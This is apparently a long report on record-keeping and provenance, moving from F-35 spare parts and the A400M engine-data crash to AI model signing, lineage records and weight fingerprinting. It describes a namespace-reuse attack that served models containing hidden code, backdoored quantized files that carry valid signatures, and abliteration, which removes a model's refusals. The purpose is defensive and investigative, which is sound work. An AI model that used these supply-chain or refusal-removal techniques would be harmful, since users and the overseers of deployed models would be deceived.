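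GAO's more recent findings are mostly about the other kind of record, the government's list of its spares. In 2012 the program decided that the US government would own F-35 parts not installed on an aircraft, but it made no plan to track them. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026), the department had no records showing how many parts it had bought or where they all were. Through fiscal year 2025, the program's inventories included only equipment worth over $1 million. Inventories in fiscal year 2026 relied on data that contractors gave to visiting officials. An inspector who starts from a contractor's list can confirm that the listed parts exist, but will easily miss parts that the contractor never listed.

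The scale of the F-35 program makes its parts hard to track. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, counts about 26 million parts, worth around $31 billion and held at more than 700 facilities. GAO found the department's records of them outdated, inaccurate and incomplete. *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (Cook, 2026) reports that about 17,000 parts worth $1.3 billion were not in the official property system. A GAO spokesperson told Cook that these parts might be in transit or under repair, so they are not necessarily lost. The main contractors typically had separate records of them, but GAO warned that those could be wrong too.

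Other parts were actually lost. An earlier GAO report, *F-35 Program* (2023), counted about a million lost parts worth $85 million. The department had reviewed the circumstances of only 2% of the losses since 2018. In March 2026, the program office still did not know the status of the lost parts.

The F-35's problems have other causes besides these records. The share of time US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, and GAO's June report cites causes such as too few spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion and software delays. Bad records make the problem harder to fix. The program office wants to spend an additional $7.3 billion on parts and materials by 2031, and without an accurate inventory it may buy things it already has. It also has to support several F-35 configurations, which need different parts and maintenance.

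### The A400M's calibration data

On May 9, 2015, an A400M military transport crashed near Seville during a test flight before its delivery to Turkey. Three of its four engines had stopped responding a few minutes into the flight, and four of the six people on board died.

A computer controls each engine, using calibration data specific to that engine to interpret its torque, or twisting force. A month after the crash, unnamed sources told Reuters that investigators were looking at whether someone had accidentally erased this data on three engines while installing software at an Airbus facility (*Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*, The Irish Times). Without the data, the computers could not interpret the engine readings. They apparently responded as designed, with a protective action meant for a fault in a single engine.

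The installation procedure included extra checks, and investigators were trying to find out why these had not caught the missing data. The pilots had little chance of noticing it, because the cockpit gave no alert on the ground and the first warning would have come when the aircraft was 120 meters in the air. Regulators had reviewed and accepted this design the year before, partly because they were relying on the installation checks.

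This was the main scenario early in the investigation, not an official finding, and Airbus said then that it was too early to draw conclusions. Ten days after the crash, Airbus had told operators to check the control units on every engine, according to DW's *Airbus orders A400M engine checks* (2015). One person familiar with Airbus's findings described a "quality" problem rather than a fundamental design flaw, which fits the account of erased data but does not confirm it.

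If the account is correct, a technician could have installed the right program on all four engines, confirmed its version number, and still released an aircraft that was unsafe to fly. An AI model's weights are also data that a program loads, so a server can have the approved software and still run the wrong model.

### What separated success from failure

The A320 recall had several advantages besides good records. The fix was cheap and quick, an older standard was available, and regulators could ground any aircraft that did not comply, a power nobody has over copies of published weights. The F-35 program had to track millions of parts moving between hundreds of sites. Better record-keeping alone would not have given the F-35 program Airbus's results.

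Still, the recall would have failed without precise identifiers. The newer standard was the one to remove, so an instruction to update the flight-control software would have been useless. The identifiers also have to cover everything that affects how the machine behaves. On the A400M, this would have included each engine's calibration data, which the program's version number could not cover.

Identifiers are of little use without a complete list of the units to check. Airlines know which aircraft they operate, so even American's first, inflated count gave it a list to check and correct. The F-35 program office had no such list of its spares. If a supplier had discovered a defect in a spare part, the office might not have found every copy, even with the exact part number.

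Reporting keeps the list current, and it works best when whoever makes a change must report it promptly. Airlines had a week to report that they had returned to L103+, but many F-35 parts arrived at bases with no electronic record to update.

Finally, someone has to check what is installed on the machine itself. Airbus had technicians read the part numbers before and after loading the software, which would catch both an outdated record and a failed installation. The earlier cases of wrong software on Airbus aircraft happened largely because people skipped this step. F-35 mechanics did check, and often found that the aircraft was fine and the record was wrong. But people learn to disregard records that are wrong this often, so the records no longer protect them when the fault is in the aircraft.

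## What can signatures and provenance records prove about a model?

The part number on an A320's identification page is useful because Airbus assigned it and regulators approved the software it identifies. Most AI models have nothing comparable. The usual record of where a model came from is the uploader's own description, and developers have only recently begun to add stronger evidence.

### What uploaders write

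On Hugging Face, this description is the model card, which has an optional base_model field for naming the model's parent. An uploader can list several parents for a merge, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. The site infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, unless the uploader specifies this. The model's page shows the parent, and users can search for every model that names the same parent.

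Hugging Face doesn't require a model card, and it only recommends linking a quantized copy to its original. Other people can sometimes add the link later. In *Add base_model metadata*, davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed adding the missing parent to a published model. The proposal was accepted, but it depended on somebody noticing the omission.

Even an accurate entry is imprecise, because it names a repository and not a particular version of the files. If the parent's owner replaces the weights, the child's card will still name the same repository.

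### Names and revisions can change

A repository's name has two parts, the account and the model. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that owners can rename a repository or transfer it to someone else. The site redirects requests from the old name to the new one.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how this can go wrong, using a hypothetical company called DentalAI whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry still work because the old name redirects to the new account. But anyone can now register the name DentalAI. If a stranger does so and uploads a different model named toothfAIry, the redirect stops, and the same programs download the stranger's model without interruption.

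The attack worked on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. Saraf and Balassiano registered some of the abandoned account names and uploaded models containing hidden code, which gave them access to the machines that ran the models on both services. After they reported this in February 2025, Google began daily scans that stop customers from deploying orphaned models.

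Revisions have a similar weakness. A program can ask Hugging Face for a branch such as "main", a tag such as "v1.0.0", or a commit, which is one saved state of the repository. Only the commit is fixed, as a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* points out. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, has a rule, *B615*, that flags any download that does not specify a commit, because an attacker could put new files behind an existing branch or tag. Commits are a much better reference than names, but they can disappear. An owner can squash a repository's whole history into a single commit, which Hugging Face warns is irreversible.

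A file has the same digest on any site. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. Users then put thousands of them on Hugging Face under names like "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Two researchers had a list of the deleted models and their SHA-256 digests. The list can identify exact copies under any name, but an uploader can avoid a match by changing one byte of the file.

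### How a developer signs a model

A digital signature links a digest to the person or organization that signed it. The signer creates the signature with a private key that only they can use, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing AI models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

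The signing program first lists all the files that make up the model, including the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights. It computes a digest of each one. If the files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ have the names $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, the resulting list, or manifest, is

$$M = \{(p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\}$$

The developer signs $M$ with the private key and publishes the signed manifest as a small separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged. A user who downloads the model checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the digests from the files on disk, and compares them with the manifest. Every digest must match. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes a demonstration in which the user signs an IBM language model, verifies it, deletes one configuration file, and verifies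 it again. The second verification fails, although the weights are intact.

Signing the whole manifest once is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine a developer's current weights with an older chat template, and every signature would still verify. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, adds that the program can compute one root digest for the manifest, so other documents can refer to the entire model by one value.

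If a developer's private key leaks, a thief could sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account, and a public log called Rekor records the signing. A user specifies whose signature to expect, and verification fails if anyone else signed.

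The log only accepts additions, so a signer cannot quietly remove an entry. A developer can search the log for signatures it never authorized, and an investigator can use an entry's timestamp to show that a signed version existed by a certain date.

Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use, including when someone uploads it to a hub or chooses it for deployment. CoSAI also wants a check just before the server loads the weights into memory. This would catch a file that someone altered on the server's disk after it passed its check on arrival.

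### Statements about how a model was made

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's digest. A provenance claim identifies the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim might give the model's score on a test. The OMS format currently covers integrity claims, and its designers plan to add fields for details such as training data and model version.

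Software developers already have formats for provenance claims. One called in-toto provides a general structure for signed statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses it to describe how a program was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA statement records who ran the build, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the digests of everything the build depended on. For a fine-tuned model, the dependencies would include the parent's weights and the training data, and the parameters would include settings such as the number of training rounds.

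A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. The two main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have sections for AI models. They can record ancestry too, but in different places:

| Record | Parent models | Datasets | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model card | base_model field | datasets field | Type of relation to the parent, plus free text |
| SLSA statement | Among the dependencies, with digests | Among the dependencies, with digests | Build instructions and parameters |
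| CycloneDX | "Ancestors" in the pedigree section | Dataset entries in the model card section | Patches and notes in the pedigree section |
| SPDX 3 | A "descendant of" relationship | A "trained on" relationship | A text field about training |

A document can be valid in either bill-of-materials format without any of this information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to make CycloneDX documents for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scored the documents' completeness at 54 out of 100 on average. Every document had the required fields, but these contain details such as a serial number and the format version, which don't describe the model. The section on the model was only 20% complete on average. About 39% of the documents named a dataset, and just 211 of the 97,940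 had a meaningful description.

These scores measure what the tool could find on public pages, so the developers may know much more than they published. When a tool automatically copies an uploader's claim into a CycloneDX field, it makes the claim easier to search but doesn't verify it.

### Linking a base model to a quantized copy

Suppose a developer signs and releases a base model. A software company fine-tunes it for medical clinics, and a hobbyist makes a four-bit copy of the company's version. Each signs the result. The digests below are invented, and show only the first eight characters:

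| File | Start of digest | Signer | Does the developer's signature verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| base.safetensors | 9c41e07b | Developer | Yes |
| clinic.safetensors | 27fa8d13 | Company | No |
| clinic-Q4.gguf | e06b52c9 | Hobbyist | No |

All three signatures are valid, but each applies only to its own file. If the company didn't change the tokenizer, the tokenizer file's digest will still match the developer's manifest. Nothing in the hobbyist's version will match, because a GGUF file combines the tokenizer and chat template with the weights. An investigator who finds clinic-Q4.gguf on a server can use the signature to show that the hobbyist signed it, but not which models it was derived from.

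Two more signed statements would connect the files:

- The company states that it made 27fa8d13 from 9c41e07b by fine-tuning, and gives the digest of its training data, the training script and the settings.
- The hobbyist states that e06b52c9 is a quantized copy of 27fa8d13, and describes the method.

The investigator looks up the statement whose output is e06b52c9, reads the input digest, and repeats this until reaching the base model, which has a valid signature from its developer. If the company never published its statement, the trail ends at 27fa8d13. A real trail may be longer, because people who make GGUF files usually convert the weights to a 16-bit GGUF file first, and that file has its own digest.

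### Checking a quantizer's statement

The hobbyist could be lying or mistaken, but someone else can check by repeating the quantization, which takes little compute. If the second result has the same digest, the statement is correct. Developers of ordinary software do this kind of check on a large scale. In continuous tests of one release of the Debian operating system, independent rebuilds exactly reproduce over 96% of the packages.

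Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at whether this would work for quantized models. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained suitable files, but none recorded all the information their procedure required. For 148 of the 198, the source weights and any calibration data were available in principle. But no file or model card fully described the software build used for quantizing, and only 19 cards gave the release of llama.cpp, the quantizing program.

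Some of these files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. They then copied the precision of each block of weights from the published file's header and set one compiler option correctly, which brought the total to seven on an ordinary x86 computer. The eighth file came from an older release and matched none of the six configurations they tried.

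The compiler option affects rounding. A processor can compute $a \cdot b + c$ in two steps, rounding after each, or in one step, rounding once, and the results may differ in the last digit. Quantization programs try many scaling factors for each block of weights and keep the best, so a tiny difference sometimes changes which factor they choose and therefore the stored weights. When Liu and Tsai quantized one model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer with default settings, the files differed for three of four quantization types. Forcing the two-step calculation made the files from the two computers match for all four types, with no measurable loss of quality for the type they tested. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this the default.

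Many quantizers run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most, and save the estimates in a calibration file. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same text and model, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The differences were tiny, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A useful statement therefore has to give the digest of the calibration file, along with the source weights, the precision of each block, the software build, and the tokenizer and other non-weight parts.

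Existing formats do not require all of this. A draft format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, records digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. It omits the calibration file, and a digest of the tool would not help someone on a different kind of computer build an equivalent tool. SLSA has general-purpose fields that could hold the missing details, but Liu and Tsai found no specification that requires them.

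The company's statement about fine-tuning would be much harder to check. The clinics' training data is probably private, and repeating the training would take far more computation than repeating the quantization and might not produce an identical result, so outsiders would mostly have to decide whether to trust the company.

### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI acknowledges this dependence on trust. Users decide whose claims to believe and can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. A signature helps by identifying who is responsible for a false claim. But as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest quantizer can put a valid signature on a file that contains a hidden backdoor.

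The signer may also not be who the user assumes. A screenshot in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on the page for Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalog. Users check signatures from this catalog with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy. The check is evidence that Meta trained the model only if the user trusts NVIDIA to have obtained the right files.

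A valid signature does not make a model safe either. The maker of an abliterated model can sign it, and may be glad to, since users can then verify that they have the genuine uncensored version. Repeating a quantization would not catch a base model designed to misbehave only when quantized, because quantizing it correctly produces the harmful file. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but it goes too far in suggesting that signatures make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature could help a developer show that someone else altered its model, but it is no defense for releasing a dangerous one.

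A signature also does not show which model a service is running. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, found that some producers sign their models, but operators still have to set up the check at download themselves. The closest thing to an automatic check is a Sigstore tool, also part of a Red Hat product, that verifies a model before the program using it starts, but only for programs the operator has labeled. This protects an honest operator from a corrupted download. Customers still have to trust the operator's claim that the check took place and that the answers came from the model that passed it, unless the server's hardware can supply separate proof.

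### Who signs models

Adoption of model signing began in earnest in 2025. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalog since March of that year, and OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April. IBM signs models in its Granite family but still calls this "an experimental feature". Google worked with Kaggle, its data science site, on a prototype that signs models when people upload them.

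There seems to be no recent count of signed models on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered the site, but it predates the OMS format. The known signed models come from the large companies that made them. People who make variants have much less reason to sign, and Liu and Tsai's results suggest that even the most popular quantized copies lack the records that would connect them to a signed original.

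Low adoption also weakens the signatures that do exist. A dishonest distributor can alter a model's files and delete the signature, and the result will look like any other unsigned model. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates this risk, but that is true only if users know that the model should have a signature.

### Should hosting sites require records?

Requiring a signature on every upload would solve that problem on the sites that adopted the rule, because a missing signature would then be a warning. This need not be much work for uploaders. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype in which people upload models with the usual tools, and the site signs the files under the uploader's account, stores the signature and records it in Sigstore's public log. Hosting sites could also reject files with invalid signatures, as CoSAI suggests.

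Requiring a parent would be harder, but when an uploader names a parent that the site already hosts, the site could automatically add the parent's digest so that the reference identifies one specific version. This would be more useful than the current base_model field, without any extra work from uploaders.

Opponents could reasonably say that people will fill in a compulsory field with anything the form accepts. A signature tied to a throwaway account doesn't identify anyone, and requiring real names would drive away hobbyists who prefer to be anonymous. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that awkward signing systems can lead people to set them up wrongly or skip verification. Uploaders can also move to another site, as they did when Civitai deleted its models of real people.

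A new rule would also leave the repositories already on Hugging Face unchanged unless their owners updated them. The site could begin with the most-downloaded ones. Agreements with the few large groups that repackage other people's models would link many of the files people run to their sources. These groups have reputations to protect and little reason to lie about a model's parent.

The site would need to test the declarations of uploaders who do have a reason. It stores both models, so it could compare their weights.

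## Can a model's weights reveal which base model it came from?

An investigator can usually identify which base model a model came from if they have the weights of both and the maker changed the base model in an ordinary way. A fingerprint is a measurable feature of a model that also appears in its descendants. The best fingerprints have separated related models from unrelated ones without error in tests on up to 770 pairs. However, most of these results come from the methods' own designers. A fingerprint that works well on average can also be weak evidence against a particular company, as a 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model showed.

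### Why the resemblance survives

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights. Two developers who start with different random weights end up with very different final weights, even if they use the same architecture and similar text. Fine-tuning starts from a model's finished weights and usually changes them only slightly.

HuRef, a method from 2024, includes a simple way to measure this. List all of one model's weights as a single long vector $a$, do the same for the other model to get $b$, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

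$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Identical weights score 1. Two vectors of $N$ independent random numbers that average zero typically score about $1/\sqrt{N}$ above or below zero, which is about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare Meta's Llama-2-7B with six of its descendants. Vicuna, a chatbot whose makers trained it on another 370 million tokens (short pieces of text), scored 0.9986. If the change in weights is at right angles to the original weight vector, that score means the change is about 5% as long as the vector. Longer training moved the weights much further. A Chinese version trained on 13 billion extra tokens scored 0.93, and CodeLlama, trained on 500 billion, scored 0.53. Even 0.53 is far above the average of 0.034 for 588 pairs of unrelated models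 in a separate test.

### What happens when someone reorders the neurons

The cosine works only if both models list their weights in the same order, and the order is partly arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons. Each row below holds one neuron's weights, and the second matrix is the first with its neurons swapped:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

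The next layer multiplies the first neuron's output by 1 and the second's by 2, then adds them. If both inputs are 1, the neurons in $W$ give 6 and 1, and the result is $1\cdot6+2\cdot1=8$. The neurons in $W'$ give 1 and 6. Swapping the multipliers too gives $2\cdot1+1\cdot6=8$ again, and the two results also match for any other input.

The two versions therefore compute exactly the same thing, but the top of the cosine formula is

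$$4\cdot(-1)+2\cdot2+(-1)\cdot4+2\cdot2=0$$

so the score is 0, as if the models had nothing to do with each other.

A matrix's singular values avoid this problem. They measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions, and they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$. Here

$$WW^\top=\begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'W'^\top=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&20\end{pmatrix}$$

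Both have the eigenvalues 20 and 5, so both versions of the layer have singular values of about 4.47 and 2.24.

However, a measure that ignores the order of the neurons has less information for telling unrelated models apart. For example, a matrix with 4.47 and 2.24 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere also has the same singular values, but it does a different calculation.

Reordering can be innocent, since conversion to the GGUF file format can also rearrange rows. When Tang and colleagues reordered everything they could in Llama-3.1-8B, its cosine similarity with the original fell to 0.04. HuRef has a second measure, which compares products of weight matrices in which the reordering cancels out, and on it the reordered model still scored 1.0000. But this measure is more sensitive to long training, and CodeLlama scored only 0.02 against its parent.

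### Weight measures that tolerate reordering

Most of these methods use the attention layers, which let a language model relate each token to earlier ones. Each attention layer has four main matrices, called query, key, value and output ($W_q$, $W_k$, $W_v$ and $W_o$).

The crudest method computes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, which measures how widely they spread around their average. This gives one number per layer, or a curve from the first layer to the last. If $s_l$ and $t_l$ are the standard deviations in layer $l$ of the two models, with averages $\bar s$ and $\bar t$, the correlation between the curves is

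$$r=\frac{\sum_l (s_l-\bar s)(t_l-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_l (s_l-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_l (t_l-\bar t)^2}}$$

Reordering a layer's weights does not change their standard deviation. But a model with 48 layers has only 48 of these values for each kind of matrix, and when the values are plotted by layer, two models' curves can have similar shapes because their makers used similar designs and training settings.

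Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, use singular values, which retain more detail. For each layer they form the products $W_qW_k^\top$ and $W_vW_o$, whose singular values stay the same if someone reorders or rescales the weights without changing what the layer computes. They keep the $r$ largest singular values, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and compute the mean squared difference between the two models:

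$$d=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}(\hat s_i-\hat t_i)^2$$

When two models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm pairs the layers up. The method relies on an earlier finding that fine-tuning mostly changes directions with small singular values and barely changes those with large ones. In a preliminary test that compared each of the four attention matrices separately, the average distance from Llama-2-7B was 0.0002 for four of its descendants and 0.0183 for four unrelated models.

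On 55 pairs, the full method reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 would mean no missed relatives and no false alarms. Wang and colleagues report the best score each method could reach on those pairs, so a threshold chosen in advance might do worse. The unrelated model OPT-6.7B scored as high as 0.50 with Llama-2-7B on a scale from 0 to 1, while heavily pruned descendants scored about 0.9.

In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to undo the reordering before making any comparison. Their method starts from the embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per token in the model's vocabulary and one column per position in the model's internal vectors.

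1. Keep only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and compute the cosine $C_{kj}$ between every column $k$ of $E_A$ and every column $j$ of $E_B$.
2. Find the one-to-one matching $\pi$ of columns that makes $\sum_k |C_{k,\pi(k)}|$ as large as possible. A negative cosine in a matched pair shows that the column's signs are reversed.
3. Apply the same reordering and sign changes to model A's query and key matrices, and compare each with the corresponding matrix in model B.
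4. Average the absolute scores over all layers.

The comparison in step 3 uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a matrix $X$, the table $G_X=XX^\top$ records how similar each row is to every other row. CKA measures how well two such tables agree, after centering each one by subtracting its row and column averages:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde G_X\tilde G_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde G_X^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde G_Y^2)}}$$

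Rotating $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $U$ leaves $XX^\top$ unchanged, because $(XU)(XU)^\top=XUU^\top X^\top=XX^\top$. AWM can therefore handle rotated query and key matrices without working out the rotations.

Eight descendants of Llama-2-7B scored between 96.8% and 99.99% when compared with it, and eight independent models scored less than 1%. Among 90 unrelated pairs, the highest score was 1.5%. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one ordinary graphics card, so a hosting site could feasibly check a new upload against dozens of well-known base models.

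### Comparing activity inside the running models

An investigator who can run both models can also compare their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. REEF, one of the best-known methods for this, gives both models the same prompts, records the activations at one layer, and compares them with CKA. Each row of $X$ now holds the activations for one prompt, so the score is high if prompts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other.

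Tang and colleagues found two problems with this. The first, a statistical one, is that ordinary CKA is misleadingly high when the number of activations per prompt, $d$, is much larger than the number of prompts, $n$. For two tables of independent random numbers, it is about $d/(n+d)$. With 200 prompts, as in REEF, and 8,192 activations, that is 0.976, and Tang and colleagues measured the same score on random data. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

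The correction did not help with the other problem, that unrelated models really do have similar activations. Seven models with no common ancestor still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with each other, all above REEF's usual threshold of 0.5. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random numbers, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so the shared architecture cannot explain all of the similarity. Training seems to make models more alike, probably because they learn from much the same text.

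*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's attention changes when one word of the prompt changes, such as "never" to "always" in "parallel lines never intersect". It takes the three largest singular values of the change in each part of each attention layer, repeats this for 60 pairs of prompts, and compares the two models' results with CKA.

Zhang and colleagues report scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones, but this gap did not hold in their larger test. With a threshold of 0.25, the method identified all 36 related models but wrongly flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated ones as related, a precision of 82%. With a threshold of 0.9, it flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 of the 36 related ones.

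Tang and colleagues' own method follows the activations through the model from layer to layer. If $h_l$ is the vector of activations after layer $l$, they compute

$$\rho_l=\frac{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}{\|h_l\|},\qquad \delta_l=\rho_l-\rho_{l-1},\qquad e_l=\|h_{l+1}-h_0\|$$

Tang and colleagues compare two models by measuring how much each layer changes its input, whether it changes it more than the previous layer did, and how far the activations have moved since the start. They compute these measures for 200 prompts, subtract the average at each layer, and compare what remains in the two models. Reordering the entries of a vector does not affect the measures, because they depend only on the lengths of vectors.

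They tested this and five older methods on 56 models from seven families, with 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. A score of 0.5 or more counted as evidence of a common origin. Five of the six methods appear here:

| Method | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of all weights | 91.7% | 0% |
| HuRef's matrix products | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | 100% | 100% |
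| AttnDiff | 100% | 71.4% |
| Layer-to-layer changes | 100% | 0% |

The cosine result covers fewer pairs because the measure does not work on the quantized models. The fixed threshold also puts some methods at a disadvantage. The cosine between unrelated models' weights is so close to zero that a lower threshold might well have detected the related models that the measure missed. REEF and AttnDiff would have done better with a higher threshold. The test did not include AWM.

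### Traces of the random starting point

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, look for traces of the random weights a model started with. Even before training, these weights make the model favor some outputs over others. To compare two models, Tong and colleagues feed both the same random inputs and list the outputs that each favors least on average. For outputs on both lists, they test whether the two models rank the inputs in a similar order.

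The correlation is tiny, around 0.006 between one small model and its untrained version, but it is detectable with 10,000 inputs. It also remains detectable after training that makes other methods fail. Tong and colleagues trained a small model on web pages and then on computer code. Its cosine with the earlier version fell to 0.59 and the score for HuRef's products fell to 0.12, both below their threshold of 0.8, but SeedPrints still matched the two versions.

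SeedPrints produces a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the models were unrelated. Tong and colleagues count anything below 0.01 as a match. That threshold is reasonable for testing a single suspect, but even if the statistics are exactly right, it accepts about one in every hundred unrelated models. Comparing one base model with all 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 32,000 false matches.

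### Do refusal fingerprints work on abliterated models?

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compare two models using the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which the usual abliteration method removes. They compute this direction for each of the middle layers, average the results into one vector per model, and take the cosine between the two vectors.

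The method identified the correct family for all 76 fine-tuned, merged, quantized or adapter-based variants tested. In a separate group of eight unrelated models, no two had a cosine similarity above 0.04. Merged models resembled their base models least, with average similarities between 0.67 and 0.79.

Xu and Sheng tested the method on only one abliterated model, which scored 0.47. Another model whose maker had weakened its refusals scored 0.50. Both scores are well above the threshold of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest, so the method would still have recognized the family. Some of the signal probably survives because an abliterated model no longer refuses harmful requests but can still distinguish them from harmless ones.

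These two scores are hard to interpret, however. Both altered models came from Llama 3 8B, while the base model on Xu and Sheng's list is Llama 3.1 8B. That difference may account for part of the drop, and they had no unaltered Llama 3 model for comparison. Xu and Sheng also suggest that a score of around 0.5 could mean someone has tampered with a model's safety training. But in their comparison of six Llama 3.1 variants, a pruned model scored only about 0.3 with the others even though nobody had set out to remove its refusals, so a low score may just mean that the model has changed a lot.

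Measures based on weights should still match an abliterated model to its base, although none of the tests described here has a separate category for abliterated models. Abliteration removes one direction out of 4,096 in a model of this size. If the weights are spread evenly over those directions, the cosine between an edited matrix and the original is $\sqrt{1-1/4096}$, or about 0.9999. AWM compares only the query and key matrices, which the usual edit does not change.

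An investigator cannot tell from a near-perfect score whether anyone removed the model's refusals. To check, they could subtract the edited weights from the base model's. The usual edit leaves a rank-one difference in each matrix it affects, which ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce.

### Marks that the maker inserts

All the fingerprints described so far use features that a model already has. A developer can also insert a mark on purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, call this a watermark and reserve "fingerprint" for features already present, but they note that other researchers mix up the two terms. The difference matters because nobody can add a watermark to copies already in circulation.

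Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, designed a mark for models that pass through several hands. Each contributor has a secret key, which selects groups of weights and gives each weight $W_{ij}$ in a group a coefficient $\phi_{ij}$. One bit of the mark is the sign of the sum

$$z=\sum_{i,j}\phi_{ij}W_{ij}$$

To write a bit, the contributor nudges the weights in the group until $z$ has the right sign and is safely far from zero. Later training may change many of these weights, but the bit survives unless $z$ changes sign. The contributor can read the mark with the key, without the original model.

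In the tests, four contributors marked a model in turn, with a round of full fine-tuning between marks. All four 32-bit marks survived intact. They also survived 8-bit quantization, and more than 90% of the bits survived 4-bit quantization. Randomly deleting 60% of the weights left 84% of one mark's bits intact. A claim counts as valid if at least 75% of the bits match. One of 200 attempts with a wrong key passed, which is about what one would expect from random guessing, with its 0.35% success rate.

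The largest of the three models in these tests had only 1.3 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the models people use now. Such marks could also help honest contributors prove their part in a model, but someone who makes an uncensored variant for a criminal purpose will not mark it. An investigator would have to rely on a mark that the base model's developer had already inserted.

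### Which methods survive ordinary changes?

Zeng and colleagues tested several methods on the same 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. For each method, they set the threshold so that no more than 1% of unrelated pairs would exceed it, which with 90 pairs means none. The table shows how many of the ten related pairs in each category the method then identified:

| Change to the base model | Cosine of all weights | HuRef's products | Standard-deviation curves | REEF | AWM |
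|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Continued pretraining | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Adding images, video or sound | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Upcycling | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Pruning | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Continued pretraining is further training on a very large scale, up to 5.5 trillion tokens in this test. Upcycling builds a larger model by copying parts of a smaller one several times and training the copies to specialize. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers. These three are the hardest for the older methods because they greatly change the weights or the shape of the matrices.

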